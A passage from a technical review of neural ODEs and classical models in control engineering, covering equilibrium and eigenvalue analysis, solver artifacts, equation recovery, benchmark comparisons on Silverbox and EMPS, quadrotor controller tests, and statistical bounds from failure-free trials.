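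Norcliffe, Bodnar and colleagues (2020), in *On Second Order Behaviour in Augmented Neural ODEs*, trained two kinds of model on the motion of a point in a plane, with a different damped oscillation in each direction. They gave both models the correct initial velocity. The augmented neural ODE had two extra variables, which training could use in any way. The second-order model had a built-in rule that velocity is the rate of change of position, so its network only had to learn the acceleration.

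Both models matched the observed positions in two training runs with different random initialisations. The augmented model's extra variables followed paths that were very different from the true velocity and changed between runs. The second-order model recovered the true velocity in both runs.

Norcliffe and colleagues also prove that infinitely many augmented models reproduce the same second-order motion, while only one acceleration function does. The weights that produce this function are still not unique, and finite recordings determine the function only at the states they contain. The built-in rule is appropriate only if the measured variable obeys a second-order law, as a pendulum's angle does but the water level in a draining tank does not.

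### Equilibria, eigenvalues and regions of attraction

Some properties do not depend on the choice of state variables. With the motor off, both versions of the pendulum model have an upright equilibrium with poles at √2 and −√2. An engineer can compute such properties for any neural ODE.

To find a model's equilibria, an engineer fixes the input and searches for states where the vector field is zero. Newton's method takes a guess, replaces the vector field by its linear approximation there, and moves to the point where that approximation is zero. Repeating this from many guesses finds most equilibria in practice, but it does not prove that there are no others. At each equilibrium, the engineer computes the Jacobian, the matrix of the vector field's partial derivatives. Its eigenvalues are the poles of the linear approximation, so their real parts show whether the equilibrium is stable, and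 nonzero imaginary parts indicate oscillation.

The two-species system that Pacifico and colleagues used is a convenient example:

x' = x(3 − x) − 2xy, y' = y(2 − y) − xy.

The vector field is zero at (0, 0), (0, 2), (3, 0) and (1, 1). At (1, 1), the Jacobian has rows (−1, −2) and (−1, −1), and its eigenvalues are 0.41 and −2.41, so the point is a saddle, which attracts trajectories in one direction and repels them in another. Both eigenvalues are negative at (0, 2) and (3, 0), where only one species survives. One can map the regions of attraction by simulating the system from many starting states and noting where each trajectory ends. Of 500 random starts, 314 ended at (0, 2) and 186 at (3, 0).

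Pacifico and colleagues applied the same analysis to their trained networks. When they trained on velocities sampled from the whole region, even the ordinary networks had the right type of equilibrium at all four points and took all 500 starting points to the correct equilibrium. The networks' eigenvalues were off by at most 1%, though the equilibria were slightly displaced.

Training on trajectories, which had made ordinary networks miss an equilibrium, was less successful. Adding a penalty for movement at the four known equilibria reduced the speed there to about 0.0006, but the largest error in the Jacobian was typically 4.6, compared with 0.12 for networks with the equilibria built in. An error of 4.6 is larger than any of the true eigenvalues, so it could easily change an equilibrium's stability. The engineer therefore has to check the slopes at an equilibrium as well as its location.

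In two other studies, the analysis exposed errors in the model. *When do neural ordinary differential equations generalize on complex networks?* (2026) trained models on networks of 64 connected nodes and ran them on networks of up to 4,096. The models approached stable equilibria that could differ from the true ones, especially when some nodes had far more connections than others. *Foundation Inference Models for Ordinary Differential Equations* (2026) found that its neural vector field had a weakly unstable spiral where the true system has a centre, a point it circles forever. Comparing trajectories alone had not revealed this error.

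A learned vector field may come close to zero without reaching it. Searches for equilibria often accept any point where the speed is below a threshold. *Trainability, Expressivity and Interpretability in Gated Neural ODEs* (Kim, Can and Krishnamurthy, 2023) uses a threshold of 0.01. With that threshold, a search on x' = x² + 0.005 would report an equilibrium at x = 0, although the state never stops there and drifts past within 45 units of time.

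The map of regions depends on how long the simulations run. Pacifico, Fanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Approximating velocity fields with planted point attractors via Neural-ODEs for classification purposes*, trained a neural ODE to sort points from two interleaved spirals by sending each spiral to its own equilibrium. The task has no plant, but its state space is a plane, so they could draw the complete map. By time 1.2, 92.2% of test points were closest to the correct equilibrium. Some trajectories that were still closer to the wrong equilibrium reached the correct one later. The slower eigenvalue at one equilibrium was −0.67, so a small deviation there takes almost seven units of time to shrink to 1% of its initial size.

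### Controllability of a learned circuit

Engineers can also apply local versions of the classical controllability and observability tests to a neural ODE. *Control-Theoretic View of Neural ODEs* does this for a simulated circuit with a resistor, an inductor and a capacitor, whose state is one current and one voltage. The model learned from 1,500 noisy trajectories. The analysis describes the state by five quantities (the two variables, their squares and their product) and computes a Gramian, a matrix whose eigenvalues measure how strongly inputs affect each direction. The model's five eigenvalues were within 1% of the true circuit's, and those of the corresponding observability matrix were within 2%.

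However, every training trajectory used a constant input of 1 volt. These data cannot separate the effect of the input from a constant term in the circuit's own dynamics, just as pendulum recordings under a single control law could not identify the motor. The agreement on controllability therefore does not show that the model would respond correctly to a changing voltage. The paper also warns that its tests are local and do not show whether inputs can move the state from one region of attraction to another. The experiment does not examine this because the circuit has only one equilibrium.

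### Eigenvalues that come from the solver

The numerical solver used in training can distort a learned decay rate, as described earlier, and it can also make a stable plant look unstable. Lu and Tsai (2025), in *Artifacts of Numerical Integration in Learning Dynamical Systems*, show that a model can fit every sample of a damped oscillation and still have eigenvalues with positive real parts. One of their test systems is a hanging pendulum with weak friction,

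θ'' = −9.81 sin θ − 0.02θ',

sampled every 0.1 seconds. For small swings, the true eigenvalues have a real part of −0.01.

If the solver takes one explicit Euler step between samples, Lu and Tsai's formula shows that the linear model that fits the samples perfectly has eigenvalues with a real part of −0.50, so its swings die out about 50 times too fast. With an implicit Euler step, which uses the slope at the end of the step, the real part is +0.48, and the swings double in size about every 1.5 seconds. The neural ODEs that Lu and Tsai trained on this pendulum had errors in the same directions.

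They recommend the implicit midpoint rule, which uses the slope halfway through the step and gives −0.0102 here. A more accurate explicit solver does not always fix the problem. In one of their examples, the fourth-order Runge–Kutta method produced growing swings for a damped pendulum, although its error would be far too small to do this for small swings sampled every 0.1 seconds. An engineer who finds an unexpected unstable eigenvalue should therefore retrain the model with a different solver before drawing conclusions about the plant.

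### Many dimensions and chaos

If a model has two state variables, one can draw its whole vector field. Kim and colleagues did this for a memory task in which the model must keep outputting the size of the last pulse on each of two channels. The drawing showed a square of states where motion almost stops, with one state for each pair of values to remember.

The drawings also helped to explain how the models handled new inputs. In one version of the task, each pair of pulses was a point between 1 and 2 units from the origin, and the resting states filled a disk with a radius of about 2. The model performed well on new points between 0.5 and 1 unit from the origin, which lie inside the disk, with a mean squared error of 0.005. The error was 0.490 for points between 2 and 4 units away, which lie outside it. The model also tended to ignore pulses weaker than 0.5, which a map of resting states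 does not show.

Models with 100 state variables learned a three-channel version of the task. Kim and colleagues needed more than ten principal components, the directions in which trajectories vary most, to account for 90% of the variation, so a two-dimensional plot of such a model leaves out much of its motion. Newton's method still works in 100 dimensions, and they ran it from 10,000 starting points. Mapping the regions of attraction is infeasible, since even ten grid points per axis would require 10¹⁰⁰ simulations.

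The method can fail on chaotic systems with only three state variables. In the Lorenz equations, the best-known example, all three equilibria are unstable and the state never settles. Eigenvalues at the equilibria then give little information about the long-term motion, and there are no separate regions of attraction to map.

Munigety (2026), in *Between Amnesia and Chaos*, argues that physically meaningful parameters do not solve this problem. The model is a simulated network of 20 masses joined by springs, trained to recall an earlier input. Every trained parameter inside the network is a physical quantity, such as a mass, a damping coefficient or a stiffness, and every state variable is a position or a velocity. At the lowest damping tested, nearby trajectories separated exponentially, at an average rate of 0.23 per unit of time. At that rate, a difference of one millionth takes about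 60 units of time to grow to 1.

Munigety concludes that one can still plot the motion and monitor the energy of such a network, but cannot tell from its equations why an input produced a particular output. This conclusion is based on the measured chaos, not on a test with users. It applies more to some trained networks than to others, because their average damping ranged from 0.07 to 0.23 and the chaos stopped once damping reached about 0.12.

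### Recovering an equation

An engineer can try to learn a short formula instead of analysing a network. The best-known method is Sparse Identification of Nonlinear Dynamics (SINDy), which Brunton and colleagues introduced in 2016. The engineer lists terms that might appear in the equation, fits all their coefficients to estimated velocities by least squares, deletes the terms with small coefficients and refits the rest.

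Suppose the plant obeys x' = 2x − x³, and the candidate terms are x, x² and x³. At x = 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2, the true velocities are 0.875, 1, −0.375 and −4, and the estimates are 0.8875, 1, −0.3975 and −4.04. The first fit gives

x' = 2.06x − 0.08x² − 0.98x³.

Deleting every term with a coefficient below 0.1 removes x², and the second fit gives x' = 2.01x − 1.01x³.

The result depends on the list of candidates. If the list contains only powers of θ, a fit to the pendulum near upright would approximate sin θ by something like θ − θ³/6. This formula is easy to read and accurate to within 0.1% up to 30 degrees, but it puts the second equilibrium, where the rod hangs, at 140 degrees instead of 180.

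Noise is also a problem for SINDy, because it needs velocities and sensors often measure only positions. If each angle measurement can be off by 0.001 radians and samples are 0.01 seconds apart, a velocity computed from two samples can be off by 0.2 radians per second, and an acceleration computed from three can be off by 40 radians per second squared. Neural ODEs avoid estimating derivatives from samples because training compares predicted trajectories with measured ones. Some versions of SINDy do the same, but Lu and Tsai point out that the choice of solver can then distort the result.

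Fronk and Petzold (2022), in *Interpretable Polynomial Neural Ordinary Differential Equations*, combine the two approaches. Their network has no activation functions and multiplies the outputs of its linear layers together. The whole network is therefore a polynomial, which algebra software can write out after training. They tested it on a simulated predator-prey system,

x' = 1.5x − xy, y' = −3y + xy,

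using 200 noise-free points from one trajectory. A second-degree network recovered all four coefficients to at least six digits, and every spurious term was smaller than one millionth.

The third-degree network could have represented the same equation but did worse. It gave 1.483 instead of 1.5 and added a constant of 0.014 to the first equation, so prey appear even when there are none to reproduce. An ecologist would notice such a term at once in a written equation, but the same error in an ordinary network would go unnoticed until someone evaluated the vector field at zero.

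### Accuracy on the Silverbox circuit

Fronk and Petzold's listed test systems are all simulated. Cruz, Renczes and colleagues (2025), in *State-Space Kolmogorov Arnold Networks for Interpretable Nonlinear System Identification*, tested a readable model on measurements from the Silverbox, an electronic circuit that behaves like a mass on a spring that stiffens as it stretches. Its equation is

mx'' + cx' + kx + αx³ = u.

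A Kolmogorov–Arnold network has an adjustable curve on each connection instead of weights and fixed activation functions, and its neurons only add their inputs. Each curve has a single input, so an engineer can plot it. Cruz and colleagues add such a network to a linear model with two state variables. They penalise large coefficients in the curves so that unneeded ones shrink towards zero.

They held the velocity and the input fixed, varied the position, and plotted the trained network's correction to the velocity. The result was a cubic curve, approximately −996x³ + 12.8x² − 24.6x − 0.115, and it kept its shape when they changed the fixed values. The plot shows that the spring stiffens, and that the nonlinearity depends on position but hardly on velocity. The number −996 is not the spring's physical constant, because the model uses rescaled data and discrete time steps.

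The table compares this model's typical test error with published results for three others.

| Model | Test error (volts) | What an engineer can read |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.0135 | Poles and gains, but no spring curve |
| Kolmogorov–Arnold state-space | 0.0039 | The shape of the spring curve |
| Deep encoder (neural network) | 0.0014 | Little without further analysis |
| Polynomial state-space | 0.0003 | Polynomial terms, in state variables without a fixed physical meaning |

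The readable Kolmogorov–Arnold model's error was 3.5 times smaller than the linear model's, but 2.8 times larger than the deep encoder's and 13 times larger than the polynomial model's. Cruz and colleagues attribute the polynomial model's success to the circuit's nonlinearity, which is a polynomial. They still class that model as a black box, even though it has an explicit formula. On a second circuit, the Kolmogorov–Arnold model again recovered a recognisable curve, but its error was 57 times the deep encoder's.

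### Are classical models any easier to read?

The parameters of a linear model fitted to data rarely have a physical meaning, unlike those of the pendulum equation. Suppose an engineer fits a linear model with 20 state variables, one input and one output to data from a vibrating machine. Its matrices contain 440 numbers, but the state variables are as arbitrary as *a* was in the pendulum example. The output's response to the input depends on only 40 independent combinations of those numbers, and no entry corresponds to a particular mass or spring.

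Model predictive control is also hard to interpret because an optimiser computes its control inputs. Even with a physical model, no short control law explains each decision.

The counter-argument is that the quantities engineers use are still easy to inspect. The linear model's 20 poles and its gain at each frequency do not depend on the choice of state variables, and an engineer can check the gain by shaking the machine with a sinusoid. The poles are also the same at every state, whereas a neural ODE generally has a different linear approximation at each one, so the engineer has to choose which states to examine.

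An optimiser's decisions can be explained too. Suppose a controller chooses the u that minimises the objective (x + u)² + u², with u limited to between −0.3 and 0.3. At x = 0.4 it chooses −0.2, following the formula u = −x/2. At x = 1 the formula would give −0.5, but the controller chooses −0.3 because the limit is active. The optimiser also calculates that relaxing this limit slightly would reduce the objective at a rate of 0.8 per unit of extra input.

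The same kind of explanation works for any MPC with a linear model, linear constraints and a suitable quadratic cost, because each set of active constraints has its own linear formula for the input. With a neural ODE, the engineer can still see from the optimiser which constraints are active, but there is no such formula, and the engineer has to examine the network's predictions to find out why a constraint became active.

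### What a readable model adds to a proof

Reading a model can help to check a proof's assumptions, but if they hold and the proof covers the plant, it adds nothing to the proved claim. The stability proof for the model θ'' = 2 sin θ + 16T did not hold for the real rod, and anyone who knew the motor's specifications could have spotted that the torque coefficient, 16, was wrong. In a neural ODE, someone would have to think of computing this coefficient as the slope of the acceleration with respect to torque, although the computation is easy.

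A proof is still necessary when the equations are readable. Doyle's fragile controller and the drifting gain in Rohrs and colleagues' experiment both came from short, readable equations.

After a failure, engineers have to find out which assumption was wrong, and a readable model might help them do this faster. Cruz and colleagues, like Fronk and Petzold, judge readability by whether the recovered curve or equation matches a known one, which does not show whether it speeds up diagnosis. A direct test would give two groups of engineers the same faulty plant, one with a readable model and the other with a black box, and compare how long each group takes to find the fault. The result would also depend on the models' accuracy. A fault that changes the Silverbox's output by 0.002 volts would stand out against the polynomial model's typical error of 0.0003 volts, but could easily go unnoticed with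 the Kolmogorov–Arnold model, whose typical error is 0.0039 volts.

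## Experiments comparing learned and classical models

Researchers compare learned and classical models using prediction tests and closed-loop tests. A prediction test compares each model's predictions with recorded data. In a closed-loop test, a controller based on each model runs the plant, or a simulation of it, and researchers measure how well the controller does its task. The two tests can rank the same models differently.

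### One step ahead or a free run

In one-step prediction, the model receives the measured outputs at every sample and predicts only the next output. In free simulation, it receives a starting state and the recorded inputs, then continues from its own predictions.

One-step scores make a model look better than it is because the next measurement is usually close to the last one. Suppose a plant obeys y⁺ = 0.99y + 0.01u, and a model always predicts no change, ŷ⁺ = y. If y starts at 0 and the input stays at 1, the one-step error never exceeds 0.01. In free simulation, the model stays at 0 while the plant approaches 1. The model ignores the input, so it would be useless for control, yet faster sampling would reduce its one-step error further.

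Floren and Swevers (2026), in *A guided residual search for nonlinear state-space identification*, prove a discrete-time version of the earlier bound on trajectory error. If each step adds an error of at most ε and the model has a Lipschitz constant L above 1, the error after N steps is at most

ε(Lᴺ − 1)/(L − 1),

and some systems reach this limit exactly. With ε = 0.001 and L = 1.05, the bound after 100 steps is 2.6. If more training halves ε but raises L to 1.10, the bound grows to 69.

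Floren and Swevers suspect that something like this happened when they trained a network on vibration measurements from an F-16 aircraft. The training loss, which involved no free simulation, fell steadily, but the complete model's free-simulation error soon rose and then fluctuated widely.

Training a network on long sequences instead of one-step errors can greatly reduce its prediction error over many steps. *Beyond Constant Parameters* (2025) compares two networks of the same design on a simulated pendulum with backlash, a gap in the gears that briefly disconnects the motor when it reverses. Over 250 steps, the prediction error was 28.8 for the network trained on one-step errors and 0.63 for the one trained on long sequences.

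*NanoBench* (2026) compared models of a palm-sized quadrotor and found that a rigid-body model gave the best one-step predictions but diverged after about 15 steps. The same model with a neural correction had the lowest total error over the whole prediction window.

Free simulation over a long recording is too strict a test for an unstable plant such as a quadrotor, because even a tiny error eventually ruins the prediction. *Nonlinear System Identification Nano-drone Benchmark* (Busetto, Cereda and colleagues, 2025) therefore scores models over several prediction lengths. It uses 75,000 samples from four aggressive flights of a drone weighing less than 50 grams.

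### Ten baselines on five benchmarks

Researchers often compare a new method only with similar ones, for example one neural network with another. In *Baseline Results for Selected Nonlinear System Identification Benchmarks* (2024), Champneys, Beintema and colleagues ran ten standard methods on five public data sets to provide a common reference. They did not tailor the methods to each problem, and they scored every model in free simulation.

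The Silverbox is the circuit described earlier that mimics a stiffening spring. The Wiener–Hammerstein system has a saturating element between two linear ones. EMPS is a positioning drive with friction. The fourth system is a pair of water tanks that can overflow, and the fifth is a pair of coupled electric drives whose sensor registers speed but not direction. The table gives typical (root-mean-square) errors for six of the ten methods on the first four systems, alongside the best of the published results that Champneys and colleagues collected.

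| Model | Silverbox (mV) | Wiener–Hammerstein (mV) | EMPS (mm) | Tanks (V) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear state-space | 6.96 | 43.4 | 5.53 | 0.588 |
| Polynomial | 0.64 | 27.3 | 5.17 | 0.413 |
| Gaussian process | 0.30 | 23.1 | 1,690 | 0.622 |
| Feedforward network | 2.80 | 310 | 133 | 2.04 |
| Recurrent network (GRU) | 1.49 | 3.97 | 220 | 0.396 |
| Recurrent network (LSTM) | 1.50 | 4.45 | 74.1 | 0.490 |
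| Best collected result | 0.36 | 0.24 | 2.64 | 0.191 |

On the Wiener–Hammerstein system, recurrent networks, which carry information from one step to the next, had about a tenth of the linear model's error. On EMPS, every neural baseline had at least 13 times the error of the linear state-space model. To explain the EMPS result, Champneys and colleagues point to the system's friction and the very different scales of its input and output signals.

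The polynomial, Gaussian process and feedforward models all learn to predict the output one step ahead from recent inputs and measured outputs. In free simulation, they have to use their own earlier predictions in place of the measured outputs. That may explain some of the largest errors in the table, although the Gaussian process also had only 1,000 training points on EMPS.

The polynomial model never failed badly. On the tanks it was almost as accurate as the best neural baseline and needed far less computation. Champneys and colleagues recommend it as a first analysis. The most accurate tank model on their list combined physical equations for the tanks with a Gaussian process. Its error was less than half that of either the best baseline or the physical equations alone.

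### Newer results on the same data

By late 2026, a neural ODE had the lowest error in some of these comparisons. In *DS3M*, Roschkowski and Gernandt (2026) connect small neural ODEs in series and use another network to estimate their starting states from recent measurements. Their model's error on EMPS was 1.8 mm, compared with 2.6 mm for the best polynomial model they list and 4.6 mm for an earlier neural ODE.

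The polynomial baseline of Champneys and colleagues had an error of 5.17 mm on EMPS, about twice that of the later polynomial model. Careful building and tuning can therefore matter as much as the choice between a polynomial and a neural model.

On the Wiener–Hammerstein system, DS3M had an error of 0.24 mV, matching the best neural result, compared with 0.42 mV for a polynomial state-space model. The main gain was training time, which fell from over 200 hours to 1.5 hours, though on different hardware. A version with a built-in energy balance reached 0.28 mV after fewer training steps.

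Other recent work does not identify a generally best model. *Non-intrusive nonlinear reduced-order modeling with variable projection* (2026) reports that a model with only quadratic and bilinear terms did relatively poorly on the tanks, and suggests that higher-order polynomials or neural networks suit them better. *Generalized Gated Recurrent Neural Networks for Nonlinear System Identification* (De Carli, Previtali and colleagues, 2026) says that neither GRU nor LSTM networks have been consistently better in benchmark comparisons. The paper's own network, which combines the two designs, outperformed both on most of the outputs tested.

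Small differences between published errors may not be meaningful. *A Novel Schur Decomposition-Based Weight Projection Method for Stable State-Space Neural-Network Architectures* (2026) uses measured data to compare several methods of keeping a neural model stable. The methods' accuracies were within each other's uncertainty on every data set except EMPS.

The test data are public, and some have been in use since 2009. Champneys and colleagues warn against looking at test scores while designing a method, because the design can then fit the test set. Roschkowski and Gernandt report one error per test, without a spread over repeated training runs. They say extra tuning helped them beat earlier results in some cases.

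### Outside the training range

One of the Silverbox tests measures extrapolation directly, using random input noise that grows steadily until it exceeds anything in the training data. The table gives errors in millivolts for the whole test and for the part within the training range. A dash means the sources give no value.

| Model | Within training range | Whole test |
|---|---|---|
| Linear state-space | 6.58 | 14.4 |
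| Polynomial baseline | 0.57 | 2.25 |
| GRU baseline | 0.95 | 2.80 |
| SUBNET (neural state-space) | 0.32 | 1.40 |
| Linear model with a neural feedback term | 0.31 | 1.13 |
| DS3M (neural ODEs in series) | 0.23 | 0.74 |
| Polynomial state-space | – | 0.26 |

DS3M has the lowest listed error within the training range, but its error over the whole test is almost three times that of the polynomial state-space model. Part of every increase in error comes from the larger signal, since even the linear model's error doubles.

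Floren and Swevers, who built the model with the neural feedback term, attribute the polynomial model's success to its cubic terms, which match the circuit's cubic spring. A polynomial form alone is not enough, because the polynomial baseline's error quadrupled. A cubic formula would also extrapolate badly on a plant that is not cubic, as it did earlier when it misplaced the pendulum's hanging equilibrium.

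Floren and Swevers ran a milder test on the F-16, training on vibrations at one force level and testing at a level 16% higher. The linear model's errors at the three sensors were 11.6%, 19.4% and 20.6% of the signal, and adding a neural feedback term reduced them to 9.2%, 12.6% and 13.3%. The neural model was therefore still more accurate slightly outside its training range. However, its training did not converge reliably with some random starting weights and some nearby settings.

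### Long-run statistics of chaotic systems

No model can predict a chaotic system's exact state for long, but a good one can reproduce the system's statistics, such as its average state and how often it visits each region of its state space. Engineers need such statistics to estimate, for example, how much fatigue a turbulent flow will cause in a structure.

Park, Yang and Chandramoorthy (2024), in *When are dynamical systems learned from time series data statistically accurate?*, trained neural ODEs on 10,000 points from one trajectory of the Lorenz equations to predict the state 0.01 time units ahead. One of these models had an average relative error below 5% on 8,000 test points, but in a long simulation it followed a path unlike almost any true trajectory.

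They then trained the same kinds of network with a second term in the loss:

|F̂(x) − F(x)|² + λ|DF̂(x) − DF(x)|².

F is the true map from one state to the next, F̂ is the model's map, and D denotes the Jacobian. The second term penalises errors in how a small change in the current state affects the next state.

The table compares the two kinds of training. The distribution error is the average distance the model's states would have to move to match the true distribution. Lyapunov exponents are the average rates at which nearby trajectories separate or approach each other.

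| Network | Trained on derivatives | Distribution error | Error in Lyapunov exponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | no | 18.97 | 9.70 |
| Multilayer perceptron | yes | 0.68 | 0.01 |
| Residual network | no | 1.36 | 10.85 |
| Residual network | yes | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| Fourier neural operator | no | 10.54 | 22.16 |
| Fourier neural operator | yes | 1.31 | 0.05 |

The models trained with and without derivatives learned the vector field about equally well, so the usual test error did not reveal that the model trained without them had the wrong statistics. That model had roughly the right positive Lyapunov exponent, about 0.9, and therefore separated nearby trajectories at about the right rate. Its main error was in the negative exponent, which measures how fast trajectories return to the region where the long-run motion takes place and is about −14.5 in the true system. Adding recordings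 of that return to the training data did not correct the statistics.

Park and colleagues explain the improvement with a property called shadowing. For some chaotic systems, if a model is close enough to the true map in both its values and its derivatives, every true trajectory has a model trajectory that stays near it forever. A match in values alone does not guarantee this, just as a small ripple in the vector field could reverse an equilibrium's stability in the earlier example. The classical shadowing theorem covers uniformly hyperbolic systems, an idealised class of chaotic systems, and does not establish whether the nearby model trajectory is a typical one.

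The derivatives in this experiment came from the known Lorenz equations. Recordings from a real plant do not contain them, and estimating them would require many pairs of nearby states. The method is therefore most useful for building a fast approximation to a slow simulator, because derivatives can be computed from the simulator.

### A quadrotor comparison on equal terms

Several papers have reported that reinforcement learning, which trains a neural controller by trial and error, outperforms classical controllers on quadrotors. In *Leveling the Playing Field*, Kunapuli, Welde and colleagues (2025) argue that many of these comparisons favored the neural controller. It was trained on the objective the test measured and on the type of path it had to follow, and in some papers it was also given the upcoming part of that path. The classical controller often had gains tuned by hand for hovering.

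The classical controller uses geometric control, an explicit law derived from the equations of a rigid body. It had the same objective, training paths and future trajectory as the neural controller, and an optimiser set its eight gains. The table shows results for a simulated quadrotor with a fixed arm, averaged over 1,000 trials. The highest possible reward is 15.

| Controller | Reward | Position error (m) |
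|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, all information | 13.62 | 0.118 |
| Geometric, no future trajectory | 11.94 | 0.318 |
| Geometric, integral action instead of future trajectory | 11.52 | 0.350 |
| Geometric, gains tuned by hand | 13.49 | 0.167 |
| Geometric, gains optimised for hovering | 13.70 | 0.153 |
| Geometric, all information | 13.79 | 0.136 |

Geometric control seemed clearly worse than reinforcement learning when it lacked the future trajectory. With all the information, it had a slightly higher reward than reinforcement learning, though its position error was still larger. The future trajectory made by far the biggest difference, and the neural controller depended on it just as much. Without it, the neural controller's reward fell to 11.56 and its position error rose to 0.406 m.

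The neural controller trained with reinforcement learning still outperformed the geometric controller on a plain quadrotor, with a reward of 14.20 compared with 13.45 and a position error of 0.119 m compared with 0.158 m. It corrected large initial errors faster but kept a small permanent offset, while the geometric controller's error went to zero. Speed mattered most in a ball-catching task. With 0.79 seconds to reach the ball, the neural controller caught 65% of balls and the geometric controller caught 30%. With 1.99 seconds, they caught 99% and 97%.

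One controller was derived from known equations, and the other was trained in a simulator that solves them. The results show how each controller performs when those equations are wrong, but not whether a neural ODE would be a better or worse model of a quadrotor, because the experiment contains no learned dynamics model.

Kunapuli and colleagues tested two such errors in simulation on the plain quadrotor. When they added motor lag and torque limits that the training simulator had left out, the neural controller's reward fell to 2.94, while the geometric controller's was 12.71. Retraining the neural controller with realistic motors raised its reward to 13.05. When they varied the mass, inertia and thrust by up to 20%, the neural controller's reward fell only from 14.20 to 13.35, and the geometric controller's fell from 13.45 to 12.01. Which controller is more robust therefore depends on the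 kind of model mismatch.

### Neural corrections to physical models

*Beyond Constant Parameters* compares dynamics models more directly by using each one in the same type of predictive controller. One model is a physical equation with fixed parameters, and another adds a neural network to the equation's output. The paper's method, HyperPM, keeps the physical equation but uses a network to predict how its parameters will change over the planning period. The controller that uses HyperPM is called HyperMPC.

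The hardware test was a race with a model car. The models learned from 36 minutes of driving by human experts. On other recordings of human driving, the prediction error was 0.0177 for the fixed-parameter model, 0.0123 for HyperPM, and 0.0091 for the added network. On the track, however, HyperPM had the lowest average cost over five 30-second runs per method.

The paper suggests that the added network generalised poorly from human driving to the inputs that the controller chose. Computing time may also have contributed. With the added network, the controller took 23.7 milliseconds to find a plan, compared with 10.6 with HyperPM, so it acted on older measurements. The comparison does not separate the two explanations. The paper also gives the racing improvement as almost 19% in its introduction and 8% in its conclusion, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

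In two simulated tasks, improvements in prediction and control were only loosely related. On the pendulum with backlash, HyperPM's prediction error was only 24% lower than the best fixed-parameter model's (0.447 against 0.588), but its controller swung the rod up in every trial, while the fixed-parameter controller never did. For a drone carrying a load on a rope, HyperPM reduced the physical model's prediction error by 73%, but the paper reports only a 9% improvement in tracking.

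Backlash has a large effect because it removes the motor's torque just when it is needed for the swing-up. Even a controller that was always given the gears' true contact state failed, because its plans treated that state as fixed. The swinging load disturbs the drone more gradually, and feedback can correct much of that disturbance without predicting it.

### When the simulated plant is a learned model

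In *CAPE*, Ali, Arrafi and colleagues (2026) tested five controllers on three learned models of a small racing car, each combining a neural network with the equations of a simple car. In the main test, each model served as the simulated plant, and the predictive controllers planned with that same model.

On data from the original car simulator, the typical error in the rate of turn was 0.0002 radians per second for the Enhanced Physics Model (EPM), 0.004 for the Deep-learning Dynamics Model (DDM), and 4.3 for the Deep Pacejka Model (DPM). The controllers then drove at 11 levels of disturbance, from none to severe. The table gives the number of levels at which each combination completed a lap.

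| Controller | DPM | DDM | EPM |
|---|---|---|---|
| PID (simple feedback) | 8 | 3 | 4 |
| RISE (robust feedback) | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| Predictive | 9 | 7 | 11 |
| Adaptive predictive | 3 | 8 | 11 |
| Robust predictive | 3 | 6 | 11 |

With the simplest controller, the least accurate model completed the most laps, but except on the undisturbed lap, the car took between 12.6 and 17.8 seconds, compared with about 6.3 for the other two models. These results are hard to compare because Ali and colleagues count a failed lap as 15 seconds when they average lap times, so a crash gives a better average than most of those slow but complete laps.

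The three predictive controllers completed every lap with EPM, which Ali and colleagues attribute to its greater accuracy. But each model also served as the simulated car, so a controller's predictions could match that car exactly even if the model described the original car badly. The laps may therefore show that EPM is easier to drive. The disturbed runs did include some mismatch between the controller's model and the simulated car, such as 5% more mass and 10% less grip.

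In a smaller test, the controller planned with one model while another simulated the car. The car stayed closest to the intended line when EPM filled both roles. With mismatched pairs it strayed further, and with some it left the track. This supports the idea that a controller's model should match its plant, but none of the plants was a real car.

### Why the best predictor may not control best

Feedback greatly reduces the effect of some model errors and amplifies others. Suppose an engineer controls the pendulum with ten times the usual gains, T = −7.5θ − 5ω, and has two candidate models. Model A has a constant acceleration error of 0.1. Model B is exact except that it omits a 0.05-second motor delay.

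In a prediction test with the slowly varying torque T = 0.1 sin t, the delay missing from model B changes the acceleration by at most 0.04, so model B looks better. In the closed loop, the constant error in model A corresponds to a tilt of only 0.1 degrees, because the controller pushes back as soon as the rod leans. But with these gains, the loop is stable only for delays up to 0.04 seconds. Because model B omits the delay, it predicts a stable loop, but the real rod oscillates more and more widely until it falls.

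The difference is timing, because feedback can correct an error that changes slowly compared with the controller's response. If the error delays the response, the correction can arrive when the rod is already swinging back and add to the motion. A prediction test on slow signals hardly measures such delays, no matter how long the recording is.

A better prediction test for control would use inputs similar to those the controller will produce and give more weight to frequencies at which the loop is close to instability. Even then, it may miss states the system reaches only under the new controller. A closed-loop trial includes those states and the computing delays, but its result applies to only one combination of model, controller and task.

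### What failure-free trials can establish

Suppose a controller fails in a fraction p of runs, and the runs are independent. The chance of seeing no failure in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the largest failure rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

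EPM's 33 completed laps with predictive controllers would therefore be consistent with a failure rate as high as about 9%. Even this figure is optimistic, because the runs used three controllers and 11 levels of disturbance, so they do not estimate a single failure rate. Five successful runs with the model car would be consistent with a rate as high as 45% by the exact formula.

To show that a controller fails in fewer than one run in a million, engineers would need about three million runs without a failure. At 30 seconds each, that is almost three years of continuous racing. If one of n runs fails, the upper bound on the failure rate rises to about 4.7/n, so engineers would need over 50% more runs.

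Comparisons of average performance are even less informative about rare failures. If a controller crashes on average once in 1,000 runs, a test of 1,000 runs has a 37% chance of including no crashes. An average can also hide bad runs that did occur. On the plain quadrotor, the geometric controller's position error averaged 0.158 m with a standard deviation of 0.20 m. Since the error cannot be negative, a standard deviation larger than the average means some trials were much worse than the average.

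Simulation makes it practical to run millions of trials, but any error in the simulator affects all of them. In Kunapuli and colleagues' experiment, the neural controller failed when the motors responded with a lag, and no number of trials with ideal motors would have revealed this. The 3/n bound applies only to the conditions from which the runs were drawn, which can change after the test if a bearing wears or the track gets wet.

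## Evidence from industrial use and safety certification

A controller in a chemical plant may run for years while valves wear and raw materials change, so its operating record could reveal problems that a few hundred trials would miss. Some of these controllers have used neural networks since the 1990s. Two vendors, Pavilion Technologies and AspenTech, published conflicting accounts of whether ordinary neural networks are suitable for this use.

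### A neural model at a Chevron reactor

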